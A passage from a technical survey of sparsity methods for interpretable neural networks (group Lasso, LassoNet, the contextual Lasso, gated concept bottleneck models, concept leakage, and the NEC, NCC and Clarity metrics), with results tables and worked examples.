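Grouping the whole subnetwork also closes the rescaling loophole. Suppose a subnetwork has one weight in each of two layers, both equal to 1, so the group has length 1.41. Multiplying one weight by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the output unchanged but raises the length to about 10, so the penalty discourages the change.

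The paper proves guarantees for a simplified version that fixes the hidden layers at their random starting values and trains only each subnetwork's last layer. This turns the problem into a group Lasso on frozen features. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the model's average squared distance from the true function shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The model also selects exactly the right inputs if the irrelevant inputs are not too closely related to the relevant ones and $\lambda$ is large enough to remove every irrelevant input but small enough to keep every relevant one. The theorem does not ensure that such a $\lambda$ exists. Each curve approaches the true effect of its input, up to a constant, if that input is independent of the others.

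The experiments train all the layers, so these guarantees do not cover the tested models. The paper also argues that training the full model converges to the minimum, but the argument shows only that the weights eventually stop changing. In a nonconvex problem, they could stop at a poor solution.

In an artificial regression task with 24 inputs, of which four mattered, the additive model and the Lasso both selected exactly those four. The Lasso's squared error was 139.7, compared with 10.6 for the additive model, because straight lines fitted the true curves badly. In an artificial classification task, the additive model again chose the right four inputs and was 94.1% accurate, while the Lasso chose six and was 74.2% accurate.

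The results on real data are more mixed. The table compares the model with the Lasso and with the same kind of network without the penalty, which uses every input.

| Data and measure | Inputs | No penalty | Group Lasso | Inputs kept | Lasso | Inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, squared error | 8 | 0.451 | 0.567 | 7 | 0.712 | 2 |
| Superconductors, squared error | 131 | 274.1 | 280.3 | 72 | 311.7 | 50 |
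| Criminal justice, accuracy | 13 | 75.3% | 75.6% | 5 | 75.4% | 12 |

On house prices, the penalty removed only one input and raised the error by a quarter. Some of this increase may come from shrinking the remaining weights, which refitting without the penalty could correct. On the criminal-justice data, the model dropped eight of 13 inputs without increasing the error. These data concern COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts re-offending. The inputs the model kept included whether a defendant is African American, which the paper takes as a sign of the tool's racial bias.

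### Penalties on the input layer

An additive model cannot represent interactions, such as a cue that matters only when another is present. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, keep an ordinary network that mixes its inputs freely, and they penalize a direct link from each input to the output. The model is $\theta^\top x + g_W(x)$, where $g_W$ is the network and $\theta$ holds the direct weights. Training minimizes

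$$L(\theta, W) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |W^{(1)}_{jk}| \le M\,|\theta_j| \ \text{ for all } j, k$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $W^{(1)}_{jk}$ is the weight from input $j$ to unit $k$ of the first hidden layer. If the Lasso sets $\theta_j$ to zero, the constraint forces all of input $j$'s first-layer weights to zero, so the input leaves the network entirely. With $M = 0$ only the direct links remain, and the model is the ordinary Lasso. A very large $M$ gives an ordinary network. The default is 10.

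A proximal step updates $\theta_j$ and the matching first-layer weights together, which produces exact zeros. But the objective doesn't penalize the later layers, so training could in principle make $\theta_j$ and the first-layer weights tiny and let the later layers scale the signal back up. Zou and Tian describe this problem.

Lemhadri and colleagues also found that LassoNet worked better when it started from a fully trained dense network and gradually strengthened the penalty, which is the opposite direction to GLM-SAGA. When it started from a sparse model, training got stuck in solutions that performed badly on new data. With frozen features, the direction would not change the solution.

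To test LassoNet's selections, 50 inputs were chosen from each of six datasets and a new network was trained on those inputs alone. With 50 pixels, the network classified 87.3% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 92.8% with all 784. On motion data from smartphones, accuracy was 84.9% with 50 inputs and 85.3% with all 561. LassoNet matched or beat the three other selection methods on every dataset.

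The reader of such a model knows which inputs it ignores but not how it combines the rest. With a sparse output layer, the reader can instead see how the model combines its features, but not how it computes them. Single pixels mean little in most photographs, so Lemhadri and colleagues suggest applying their method to the outputs of image-processing layers, but they leave this to future work.

*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) places a square matrix $B$ between the inputs and the network $g$, so that the prediction is $g(Bx)$. Each row of $B$ defines one weighted combination of the inputs, so a group Lasso on the rows removes combinations. Each column holds one input's weights in all the combinations, so a group Lasso on the columns removes inputs. A further penalty shrinks the weights in $g$, which should also limit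 how far training can lower the penalties on $B$ by shrinking $B$ and enlarging $g$'s weights to compensate. Training uses ordinary gradient steps followed by truncation.

On data about blog posts, the method of Tan and colleagues kept about 31 of 280 inputs and 11 combinations. Its relative squared error was 0.363, compared with 0.424 for an ordinary network and 0.492 for LassoNet, which kept about 33 inputs. On gene data from 295 people in an Alzheimer's study, it kept 139 of 192 genes, far too many for a short explanation, and the difference between its error and the ordinary network's was within the noise. In one simulation with correlated inputs, LassoNet selected more of the relevant inputs (97% against 91%), but also more of the irrelevant ones (58% against 9%).

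Even the blog model is only partly readable. Its 11 combinations of 31 inputs involve up to 341 weights. A reader can examine these combinations, but because they feed into a non-linear network, cannot express a prediction as a sum of their contributions.

### Penalize, prune and fine-tune

Bernaerts and colleagues applied a strong group Lasso penalty to a network while it was still learning. The network predicted 16 electrical properties of 1,213 mouse neurons from the activity of 1,000 genes, passing the gene data through a narrow middle layer of two or 64 units. The penalty acted on the first layer and treated each gene's weights as one group.

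Performance improved for several passes through the data, then fell quickly, and later slowly improved again. Overfitting cannot explain the drop, because performance also fell on the training data. The researchers suspect that training mainly reduced the prediction error for about ten passes and then mainly the penalty for the next ten. This is plausible because the error's gradient usually shrinks as the fit improves, while the penalty's gradient stays the same size for every non-zero group. The researchers saw the same pattern when they applied a Lasso to single weights.

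A researcher who stopped at the first peak would have had an accurate network with hardly any sparsity. One who stopped soon afterwards would have concluded that sparsity ruins the predictions. Bernaerts and colleagues instead let the penalty finish its work and then repaired the damage:

1. Train with a strong group Lasso until the weights settle.
2. Keep the 25 genes whose groups of first-layer weights are longest, and delete the others.
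3. Continue training without the group Lasso.

The last step also undoes the shrinkage of the remaining weights, much as refitting does for a linear model. Some image classifiers with very short output layers also select features and then retrain.

The strength of the penalty mattered even though pruning always left 25 genes. With a very weak penalty, the groups had similar lengths, so pruning picked genes more or less arbitrarily and the final network performed badly. Penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 gave similar selections and performance.

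Learning non-linear features helped a little. With two middle units, the finished network explained 40% of the variation in the electrical properties. A linear model with the same two-number bottleneck explained 35%, and one without the bottleneck also explained 40%. On a second set of 3,395 neurons, the network with 64 middle units explained 29%, compared with 25% for the better linear model.

The selected genes varied with the network's random starting point. When the researchers trained the two-unit network ten times from different starting points, only two genes appeared in all ten selections, and two runs shared 13 of their 25 genes on average. With 64 middle units, 16 genes appeared every time. The data were the same in every run, so this instability adds to the kind that Tibshirani measured by resampling his data. Restricting the candidates to 423 genes related to ion channels made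 the two-unit network's selections more consistent, with 13 genes appearing in every run, but the network explained slightly less of the variation.

### Selecting features separately for each input

All the penalties so far select one set of features for the whole dataset. *The Contextual Lasso* (Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn, 2023) lets the selection change from case to case. It divides the inputs into explanatory features $x$, whose effects the user wants to interpret, and contextual features $z$, such as time or place. A network computes the weights $\beta_j(z)$ from the contextual features, and the prediction is the sum $\sum_j x_j \beta_j(z)$ plus a constant.

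For example, one model predicts apartment prices in Beijing with location as the context. In the inner city, where older buildings tend to have no elevator, the weight for having an elevator is zero and a higher floor lowers the price. Outside the inner city, the floor mostly has no effect.

The method limits the sum of absolute weights, averaged over the training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \beta(z_i) \rVert_1 \le \lambda$$

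The final layer enforces the limit by finding a single threshold for all the examples and using it in the Lasso's rule. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the network outputs weights of (0.80, 0.30) for one apartment and (0.20, 0.05) for another. A threshold of 0.10 changes them to (0.70, 0.20) and (0.10, 0), whose absolute sums average 0.5. The first apartment keeps both features and the second keeps one. The threshold stays fixed after training. Rescaling cannot weaken the limit, because the explanatory features are measurements that the network can't change.

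Thompson and colleagues tested this on the energy use of a Belgian house, with 25 temperature, humidity and weather readings as explanatory features and the time as context. The losses in the table are relative to the loss of a model that always predicts the same value.

| Model | Relative loss | Average readings used |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.690 | 11.6 |
| Ordinary deep network | 0.433 | 25 |
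| Weights computed from context, no limit | 0.387 | 25 |
| Contextual Lasso | 0.356 | 2.8 |

The contextual Lasso had the lowest loss and used the fewest readings, but its average of 2.8 readings is low partly because of the night hours. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the median share of readings with a non-zero weight was 0%. When every weight is zero, the prediction is just the constant. If the constant also varies with the context, as it does in the Beijing model, the explanation is very short because the opaque part of the model produces the entire prediction.

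A grouped version predicts the progression of Parkinson's disease from 16 characteristics of a patient's voice, with age and sex as context. It used 1.6 characteristics on average and had a relative loss of 0.113, while the group Lasso used 4.2 and had a relative loss of 0.710. But the 5,875 recordings came from only 42 patients, and the researchers split the recordings at random into training and test data. Age and sex may often be enough to identify a patient whose other recordings were in the training data, so the result might not hold for new patients.

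The method has no theoretical guarantees yet. The user also has to decide which inputs count as context, and photographs have no obvious division between context and other inputs.

### A gate in front of the output layer

In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) apply input-dependent selection to image classifiers. They split a frozen network's features into concepts and measure how strongly each concept is present in an image. A gate then sets most of these values to zero before they reach a sparse output layer. The gate and the output weights train together, while the concepts stay fixed.

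They added the gate because an elastic net on the output weights, even at 99% Lasso, hardly reduced the total number of features used. They call a concept active for an image if its value and its weight for at least one class are both non-zero. Concept values are rarely exactly zero, so almost any concept used for some class is active in every image.

| Model | Active, ImageNet | Accuracy | Active, birds | Accuracy | Active, scenes | Accuracy |
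|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 93.7% | 78.1% | 99.95% | 74.4% | 90.6% | 50.7% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 70.2% | 78.8% | 98.7% | 75.4% | 63.3% | 51.7% |
| Schrodi and colleagues, no gate | 100% | 79.8% | 100% | 75.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| Schrodi and colleagues, with gate | 1.4% | 79.3% | 32.1% | 75.0% | 8.9% | 51.2% |

On ImageNet, the gate reduced the average number of active concepts from 3,000 to 42 and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The model of Oikarinen and colleagues had 4,238 active concepts, and that of Srivastava and colleagues had 3,019.

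The model can have 3,019 active concepts with five features per class because the 1,000 classes use different concepts. Checking the score of a single class still means reading only about five products. The total number of active concepts matters more to someone who wants to know everything that could have changed the prediction, since a change in any class's score might change it.

Schrodi and colleagues think the Lasso is unlikely to remove many concepts from every class, because their models became less accurate with fewer concepts available. A group Lasso would more strongly favour removing whole concepts, but it would also reduce accuracy. The gate avoids this loss of accuracy by keeping all the concepts in the model and using only a few at a time.

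They tried three gates, each of which learns an offset for every concept. The first subtracts the offset and sets negative results to zero. The second leaves values above the offset unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Both need an extra penalty to keep the number of active concepts low, and that number also shifts with the other training settings. The third subtracts the offsets and keeps the $k$ largest results. It needs no penalty, and $k$ alone controls the number of active concepts. The results in the table use this gate, with $k = 42$ for ImageNet.

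In early experiments, the classifier relied too heavily on a single concept. The researchers therefore added dropout, which sets randomly chosen gated values to zero at each training step. A classifier that depends on one concept then fails whenever that concept is set to zero, so training spreads the weight over several. This sometimes improved accuracy too, though no single dropout rate was best across datasets. Dropout tends to make explanations longer, but a decision that rests on one concept is fragile because a single wrong value can overturn it.

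### Short explanations without a fixed list

A gate suits varied classes, such as the pineapples De Santis and colleagues describe, because a peeled pineapple and a pineapple field can each have a short explanation with different terms.

In exchange, readers can no longer tell from a class's list of weights which concepts the model will use. With the gate of Schrodi and colleagues, the weights stay the same for every image, so the list still contains every concept the model could use. The weights in the contextual Lasso change with location, so an auditor who wants to know whether elevators ever affect the price has to check every location.

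A gate that keeps the $k$ largest values also makes each concept's contribution depend on the values of the others. In the invented bird table, the cardinal score uses a red beak (value 0.9, weight 2.0), a head crest (0.8, 1.5) and grey wings (0.3, −1.0), plus a constant of 0.2. If a gate without offsets keeps two concepts, the beak and the crest pass, and the score is 3.2. If a leaf then hides most of the crest and its value drops to 0.2, grey wings take its place and the score falls to 1.7. This drop of 1.5 is larger than the 0.9 expected from the crest's weight alone, because the score loses the crest's whole contribution and gains the negative contribution of the grey wings. To predict the effect of a change, a reader therefore also needs the values of the concepts that the gate left out, which a short explanation omits.

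Schrodi and colleagues describe a whole class by averaging each concept's contribution over the images of that class. For pineapples, concepts such as the fruit's texture and leaves have the largest averages. A concept that decides the prediction for only a few unusual photographs has a small average, so it would not appear in the summary.

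## Hidden information in named concepts and how far sparsity limits it

A short sum helps a reader only if each value in it represents just the concept it is named after. Suppose a network gives "red beak" a value of 0.90 for every cardinal and 0.95 for every oystercatcher. Both values are right, since both birds have red beaks, but the gap of 0.05 also reveals the species, and an output layer with a weight of 100 turns it into a 5-point difference in score. Leakage is this extra information about the class that a concept's value carries beyond the named concept.

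*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains why ordinary training allows a concept's value to carry hidden information. Training rewards accurate prediction of the concept but does not penalize any other information in the value. In principle, one value could encode the whole photograph and still predict its concept perfectly.

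To measure leakage, they hid some attributes from the models. For the birds, 12 random groups of attributes served as concepts and the other 15 groups stayed hidden. They trained one classifier to predict each hidden attribute from the true concepts, and another to predict it from those concepts plus the model's values. If the values contained only the concepts, the second classifier would have no advantage. The table gives its advantage as a share of the total uncertainty about the hidden attributes.

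| Images | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept model | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, concept model | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects (MPI3D) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Coloured shapes (Shapes3D) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
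| Animals (AwA2) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the bird dataset, the concept model's values held as much hidden information as an ordinary network's. The penalty in the table pulls each value towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so the value can carry little other information. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on the simple objects dataset fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The concepts in that dataset are weak predictors of the class, so about three quarters of the original accuracy had come from hidden information.

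A Lasso on the output weights can limit how many leaky concept values each class score uses, but it does not change the values themselves.

### Copying a network with random concepts

Concepts can leak even if nobody trains them. Take a network with two features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that scores a class as $3a_1 + 6a_2$. Now invent two concepts by mixing the features with arbitrary weights:

$$\text{pizza} = 2a_1 + a_2, \qquad \text{violin} = a_1 - a_2$$

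Neither name has anything to do with the images, but $3 \times \text{pizza} - 3 \times \text{violin}$ equals $3a_1 + 6a_2$. An output layer with weights 3 and −3 therefore reproduces the original score for every image, even though its explanations would refer only to pizzas and violins.

The same trick works for any number of features $d$, provided there are at least as many concepts $k$. Srivastava and colleagues prove this for concepts that are random weighted sums of the features. Let $w$ be the original weights for one class, and $v_{\max}$ the largest variance of the features in any direction. The best linear copy of the class score then has an expected squared error of at most

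$$\begin{cases} v_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert_2^2 & \text{if } k < d \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } k \ge d \end{cases}$$

With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 bring it to zero. The label-free ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues has about 4,500 concepts built on 2,048 features, so a dense output layer could match the original network even if every concept were random.

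Classifying images doesn't require a perfect copy, because the right class can still score highest when all the scores are somewhat off. *Concept Flow Models* tests this with random phrases from a dictionary, using CLIP to score how well each phrase fits each image. On CIFAR-10, 64 phrases were enough for about 90% accuracy, although CLIP's features have 512 dimensions. The next table compares random phrases with concepts that a language model wrote for the task, using output layers without a sparsity penalty.

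| Images | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Written concepts | CLIP features, no concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 94.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 77.53% |
| Human actions (UCF-101) | 202 | 79.15% | 84.62% | 95.00% |
| Birds (CUB) | 400 | 52.23% | 65.13% | 71.68% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78% | 69.86% | 75.25% |

The model reached 69.86% accuracy on TinyImageNet with sensible concepts, only about one point more than with nonsense concepts. This accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model learned its concepts.

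### Why fewer weights make copying harder

If the output layer may use only one of the two invented concepts, it can no longer copy the original score exactly. If the two features are uncorrelated and vary equally, "pizza" alone accounts for 64% of the variation in that score, and "violin" alone for 10%. With 512 such features, five random concepts would account for only about 1% on average. A sparse layer can do better than this average by picking the best five concepts for each class from a long list, but a perfect copy needs many more. A real concept such as "red beak" can separate a cardinal from most other birds by itself. Limiting the number of weights should therefore reduce accuracy more with random concepts than with real ones.

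Srivastava and colleagues tested this by limiting each model to an average of five features per class. The random models use an untrained concept layer.

| Images | Network's training | Random | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Images with captions (CLIP) | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Images with captions (CLIP) | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet | Images with captions (CLIP) | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
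| Birds (CUB) | Images with captions (CLIP) | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| Birds (CUB) | Birds | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

In most rows, the random concepts are much less accurate than the named ones, but their accuracy rises quickly as the limit on features per class increases. With the network trained on ImageNet, the random concepts averaged 61.97% accuracy over limits from 5 to 30, compared with 41.49% at a limit of five. The researchers conclude that a limit of five controls leakage.

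The last row is hard to reconcile with that, because random concepts reached 68.91% on birds with five features per class, 15 points more than the label-free model. The network had already trained on these species, so its features probably differ so much between species that almost any mixture of them is informative. Sparsity gives much less protection against hidden information in that case, and people often build concept models on networks trained for the same task.

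A sparse layer can also keep the wrong concepts. *Concept Flow Models* found that stronger elastic net penalties generally lowered accuracy with random phrases, but a penalty cannot stop the layer from using concepts meant for one class to predict another. In one example, a flat concept model trained without a sparsity penalty used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to classify a cat. The paper instead proposes a decision tree that first separates animals from vehicles and gives each branch its own concepts. On CIFAR-10, this cut accuracy with random phrases to 76.46%, while accuracy with written concepts still reached 91.59%. On TinyImageNet, accuracy with random phrases still reached 64.89%.

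### NEC and NCC

Since accuracy with meaningless concepts depends on how many the model can use, a fair comparison has to hold that number fixed. Srivastava and colleagues use the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the formal version of features per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[w_{cj} \ne 0]$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the weight is non-zero and 0 otherwise.

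De Santis and colleagues instead count the concepts that matter for a single image, with a measure they call the number of contributing concepts (NCC). The contribution of concept $j$ to class $c$ in image $i$ is the absolute value of weight times concept value, $u^{(i)}_{cj} = |w_{cj} f^{(i)}_j|$. Sort these contributions from largest to smallest, and add them up until they reach a share $\tau$ of the total. NCC is the number needed, averaged over all $N$ images and all classes:

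$$\text{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \min\Big\{ m : \sum_{s=1}^{m} u^{(i)}_{c,(s)} \ge \tau \sum_{j=1}^{k} u^{(i)}_{cj} \Big\}$$

where $u^{(i)}_{c,(s)}$ is the $s$-th largest contribution. They set $\tau$ to 0.95.

Suppose the contributions to one class are 3.0, 1.5, 0.4, 0.08 and 0.02. They total 5.0, so the target is 4.75. The first two add up to 4.5 and the first three to 4.9, so reaching the target takes three concepts for this image. NEC counts five for the same class, because all five weights are non-zero. With $\tau = 1$, NCC would also count five, and the two measures are always equal at that setting if no concept value is exactly zero.

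The two contributions that NCC leaves out total 0.1, so if a rival class is 0.05 behind, they may be the reason it lost. The average also includes every class, even the many species that are implausible for a given photograph. De Santis and colleagues note that one can count only the predicted class instead.

They prefer NCC because NEC is so restrictive when there are few classes. For seven types of skin lesion, NEC = 5 allows at most 35 concepts in total. They fitted their model, M-CBM, under both limits:

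| Images | Classes | Concepts used, NEC = 5 | Concepts used, NCC = 5 | Accuracy, NEC = 5 | Accuracy, NCC = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | 7 | 29 | 47 | 69.38% | 72.75% |
| Birds (CUB) | 200 | 253 | 271 | 72.54% | 73.70% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,343 | 2,572 | 71.23% | 72.18% |

Switching to NCC added about one point on the datasets with many classes and 3.4 points on skin lesions. NCC = 5 is the looser limit everywhere because it ignores the last 5% of each total, which may explain the one-point gain. The larger gain on lesions fits the argument, but it comes from only one dataset.

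### Accuracy at equal sparsity

De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM, which takes its concepts from inside the trained network, with earlier methods at the same NCC. The "average" columns show results averaged over six NCC limits from 5 to 30.

| Model | Birds, NCC = 5 | Birds, average | ImageNet, NCC = 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67% | | 76.15% | |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 74.18% | 72.18% | 73.64% |
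| VLG-CBM, class-agnostic | 69.12% | 72.25% | not run | not run |
| Label-free model | 58.08% | 71.09% | 62.20% | 69.08% |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.12% | 66.19% | 60.23% | 69.98% |

With about five concepts per decision, M-CBM came within three points of the original network on birds and four on ImageNet. Its lead over the label-free model was 15.6 points on birds at NCC = 5 but only 3.1 points on average over the six limits. Leakage would produce this pattern, because a longer sum makes up for poorly chosen concepts. (Discover-then-Name runs on CLIP's features, so its results also reflect a different network.)

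M-CBM's lead on ImageNet depends on which model names the concepts and labels the images. When the open-source InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1, accuracy at NCC = 5 fell from 72.18% to 56.76%, below that of the label-free model. On birds, it fell only to 71.40%, and the average over the six NCC limits barely changed, from 74.18% to 74.02%, even though the bird model became much worse at predicting its own concepts. Its class accuracy therefore probably does not depend much on what the concepts mean. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the bird and lesion datasets may be more prone to leakage because telling their classes apart takes less information.

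### Replacing the names with random words

A more direct test replaces the concept names with nonsense and keeps the rest of the method. De Santis and colleagues drew random words from a dictionary and put "bird" in front, giving phrases such as "bird pizza". The prefix makes the labelling model more likely to find the "concept" in some photographs. The researchers then built each bird model as usual.

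VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5, with random words as well as with real concepts. This happens because the method ties its labels to species. If only the cardinal's list includes "bird pizza", a layer that learns to predict that label has learned to recognize cardinals, and the output layer then needs just one weight to classify them.

Such a model's explanations are about as short as possible, but worthless. Limiting the number of weights helps only if each concept carries little hidden information about the class, so that the model would need many concepts to predict the class from it. If a single concept encodes the class, a stricter limit doesn't help. VLG-CBM's high accuracy with five features per class is therefore weak evidence that it uses its concepts as their names suggest.

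The class-agnostic variant removes this tie. Accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random names, and shorter explanations again reduced accuracy. Real concepts did slightly better than random words at low NCC. The difference was clearer for M-CBM, which with real concepts beat the random versions of both methods at an NCC of 3 to 5. From an NCC of about 10 upwards, its accuracy was similar to that with random words.

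For these methods, limiting each decision to about five concepts makes the meaning of the concepts matter, but it does not eliminate leakage. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that models with random words remain far more accurate than chance, which is 0.5% for 200 species. A layer trained to detect "bird pizza" still learns some visual pattern that can help tell species apart.

### Replacing the values with yes or no

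Random words can test a method, but they can't show whether a particular model with sensible concept names relies on leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) checks this by rounding the concept values. For example, a value of 0.8 for "red beak" becomes "yes". This preserves the model's answer about the beak but removes any extra information in the decimals.

They used computer-generated pictures of two types of robot, which differ in features such as the shape of their feet. When CLIP had labelled the concepts, rounding made the label-free model clearly less accurate. Correcting all the concepts with the dataset's labels also lowered its accuracy, from 71.9% to 53.6%. Correcting concepts should raise accuracy, and it did so, from 84.5% to 92.0%, for a concept model trained on the concepts that truly define the robot types. The researchers conclude that models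 with automatically labelled concepts rely on leakage, and they saw the same drop on two real datasets.

Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Rounding also removes real uncertainty, such as a value of 0.6 for a half-hidden beak. An output layer fitted to values in a narrow range may also predict poorly when it receives only zeros and ones. Still, the drop matters in practice whatever its cause, because a user who corrects a concept also replaces its value with a zero or a one.

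### Whether the active concepts are in the picture

An explanation can also fail by listing concepts that the photograph does not show. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) measured how often this happens, using the human labels for 312 attributes in the bird dataset. Its measure is precision, the share of an image's active concepts that people had marked as present.

In their main models, a gate computed from each photograph switches off most concepts for that photograph. Sparsity is the share of concepts that are off, and it doesn't come from a penalty on output weights. They compared three types of gate. The first has a Lasso-style penalty on the gate values ($\ell_1$), the second has a penalty on the number of open gates ($\ell_0$), and the third treats each gate as a random switch that is nearly always off by default (Bernoulli). The concept values came either from CLIP or from a layer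 trained on the human labels.

| Source of concept values | Gate | Accuracy | Sparsity | Active concepts per image | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | $\ell_1$ | 68.8% | 0.974 | 8 | 0.175 |
| CLIP | $\ell_0$ | 83.2% | 0.837 | 51 | 0.153 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 0.956 | 14 | 0.182 |
| Human labels | $\ell_1$ | 77.3% | 0.941 | 18 | 0.474 |
| Human labels | $\ell_0$ | 80.0% | 0.843 | 49 | 0.339 |
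| Human labels | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 0.966 | 11 | 0.538 |

The two Bernoulli models have almost the same accuracy and explanations of similar length. But in the model with CLIP's values, only two or three of the 14 active concepts are typically present, compared with about six of 11 in the other. The most accurate model in the table has the lowest precision, 0.153. This is not far above random choice, since switching on nearly all the attributes gives about 0.11.

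The usual measure, the share of all 312 attributes that a model gets right, would have hidden the problem. It is 88.2% for the first model in the table and 90.2% for the last, because most attributes are absent from most photographs, so a model that marks nearly every attribute absent is right about most of them.

Higher sparsity generally came with higher precision. One model, trained on the human labels without a gate, kept only concepts whose values exceeded a threshold. Raising its sparsity from 0.48 to 0.94 raised precision from 0.19 to 0.65 but lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 61.7%. With CLIP's values, keeping the top four concepts instead of the top 64 raised precision only from 0.14 to 0.22. Shortening the list raises precision if the model ranks the true concepts first, which CLIP hardly does for bird attributes.

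Panousis and Marcos also tested models with sparse output weights, and the penalty barely improved precision. The label-free model had a precision of 0.169. A "post-hoc" concept model, which also takes its concept values from CLIP, stayed between 0.10 and 0.11 under all the elastic net settings they tried. These methods were at a disadvantage because they had to use the dataset's 312 attributes instead of their own, much larger concept lists. The test also counts a concept as active if the absolute value of its contribution is large. If the absence of webbed feet correctly supports "cardinal", the test can count "webbed feet" as active and therefore as an error.

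Precision does not capture every kind of leakage, either. In the cardinal and oystercatcher example, both birds have a red beak, so a model that tells them apart by the decimals would have perfect precision on "red beak".

### One score or three

Panousis and Marcos combine sparsity $S$, precision $P$ and accuracy $A$ into a single score, their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{S} + \dfrac{1}{P} + \dfrac{1}{A}} = \frac{3SPA}{PA + SA + SP}$$

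For the best model in the table, this is $3 / (1/0.966 + 1/0.538 + 1/0.775) = 0.72$.

They argue that a model has to do well on accuracy, sparsity and precision to be interpretable. A model with perfect accuracy and sparsity but zero precision explains nothing, yet an ordinary average would give it 0.67, while the harmonic mean gives it zero. In their user study, Clarity tracked people's trust in the models slightly better than precision alone.

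But away from zero, a harmonic mean lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, as any average does. In the paper's results, a standard concept model with 61.7% accuracy, a sparsity of 0.936 and a precision of 0.653 has a Clarity of 0.71 by the formula. (The paper prints 0.63, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision without sparsity.) The best model, with 77.5% accuracy and a precision of 0.538, scores 0.72. These scores are nearly equal, although the best model is 16 points more accurate and the standard model's explanations are right noticeably more often. A doctor who checks every concept would prefer the standard model, while a company that sorts millions of photographs would prefer the more accurate one.

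Sparsity also has very little influence on the Clarity score. If the best model had 51 active concepts per image instead of 11, with the same accuracy and precision, its Clarity would fall only from 0.72 to 0.69, even though a reader would have almost five times as many concepts to check. Adding concepts that are never active would even raise the score, since it increases the share of concepts that are off.

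Clarity is useful as a warning, because a very low value means that at least one of its three parts is very low. A table of the three parts, with the number of active concepts instead of the share that are inactive, is better to report because it also shows which part is low. Both clarity and the table include precision, which requires human labels for every concept in every test image, and most models with automatically chosen concepts lack these labels.

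## Fixed limits on features per class in place of a penalty

With a penalty, researchers choose λ and then find out how many features each class uses. Thomas Norrenbrock, Bodo Rosenhahn and their co-workers at Leibniz University Hannover set that number in advance. Their image classifiers typically use 50 features in total and five per class. The earliest version uses penalties to pick the features, and later versions use exact limits instead.

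### The SLDD-Model selects with a group penalty

Norrenbrock and colleagues call their first classifier the SLDD-Model, for "sparse low-dimensional decision". They build it in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network with an extra loss that makes its features respond to different places in the image.
2. Select 50 of its 2,048 features.
3. Fit a sparse output layer on those 50, with an average of five features per class.
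4. Freeze this layer and retrain the rest of the network.

The extra loss in step 1 is the feature diversity loss. The network computes each feature as the average of a map, a grid with one value for each region of the image. Let $m_{jp}$ be the value of feature $j$'s map in region $p$, and $\hat c$ the predicted class. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_p \max_j \hat s_{jp}, \qquad \hat s_{jp} = \frac{e^{m_{jp}}}{\sum_{p'} e^{m_{jp'}}} \cdot \frac{f_j}{\max f} \cdot \frac{|w_{\hat c j}|}{\lVert w_{\hat c}\rVert_2}$$

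The first fraction distributes a total of 1 over the regions according to where the feature responds. The other two give more influence to features that are active and have a large weight for the predicted class. In each region, only the feature with the highest value counts. Without the scaling, the sum over all regions is 1 for two features that both respond only to the beak, and 2 if one responds only to the beak and the other only to the wing. Training therefore favours the second pair.

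With a dense output layer, this loss left accuracy on the bird photographs unchanged at 86.6%. With five features per class and no retraining, it raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.0%. Duplicate features do more harm in the smaller layer because each one wastes a fifth of the terms in a class's sum.

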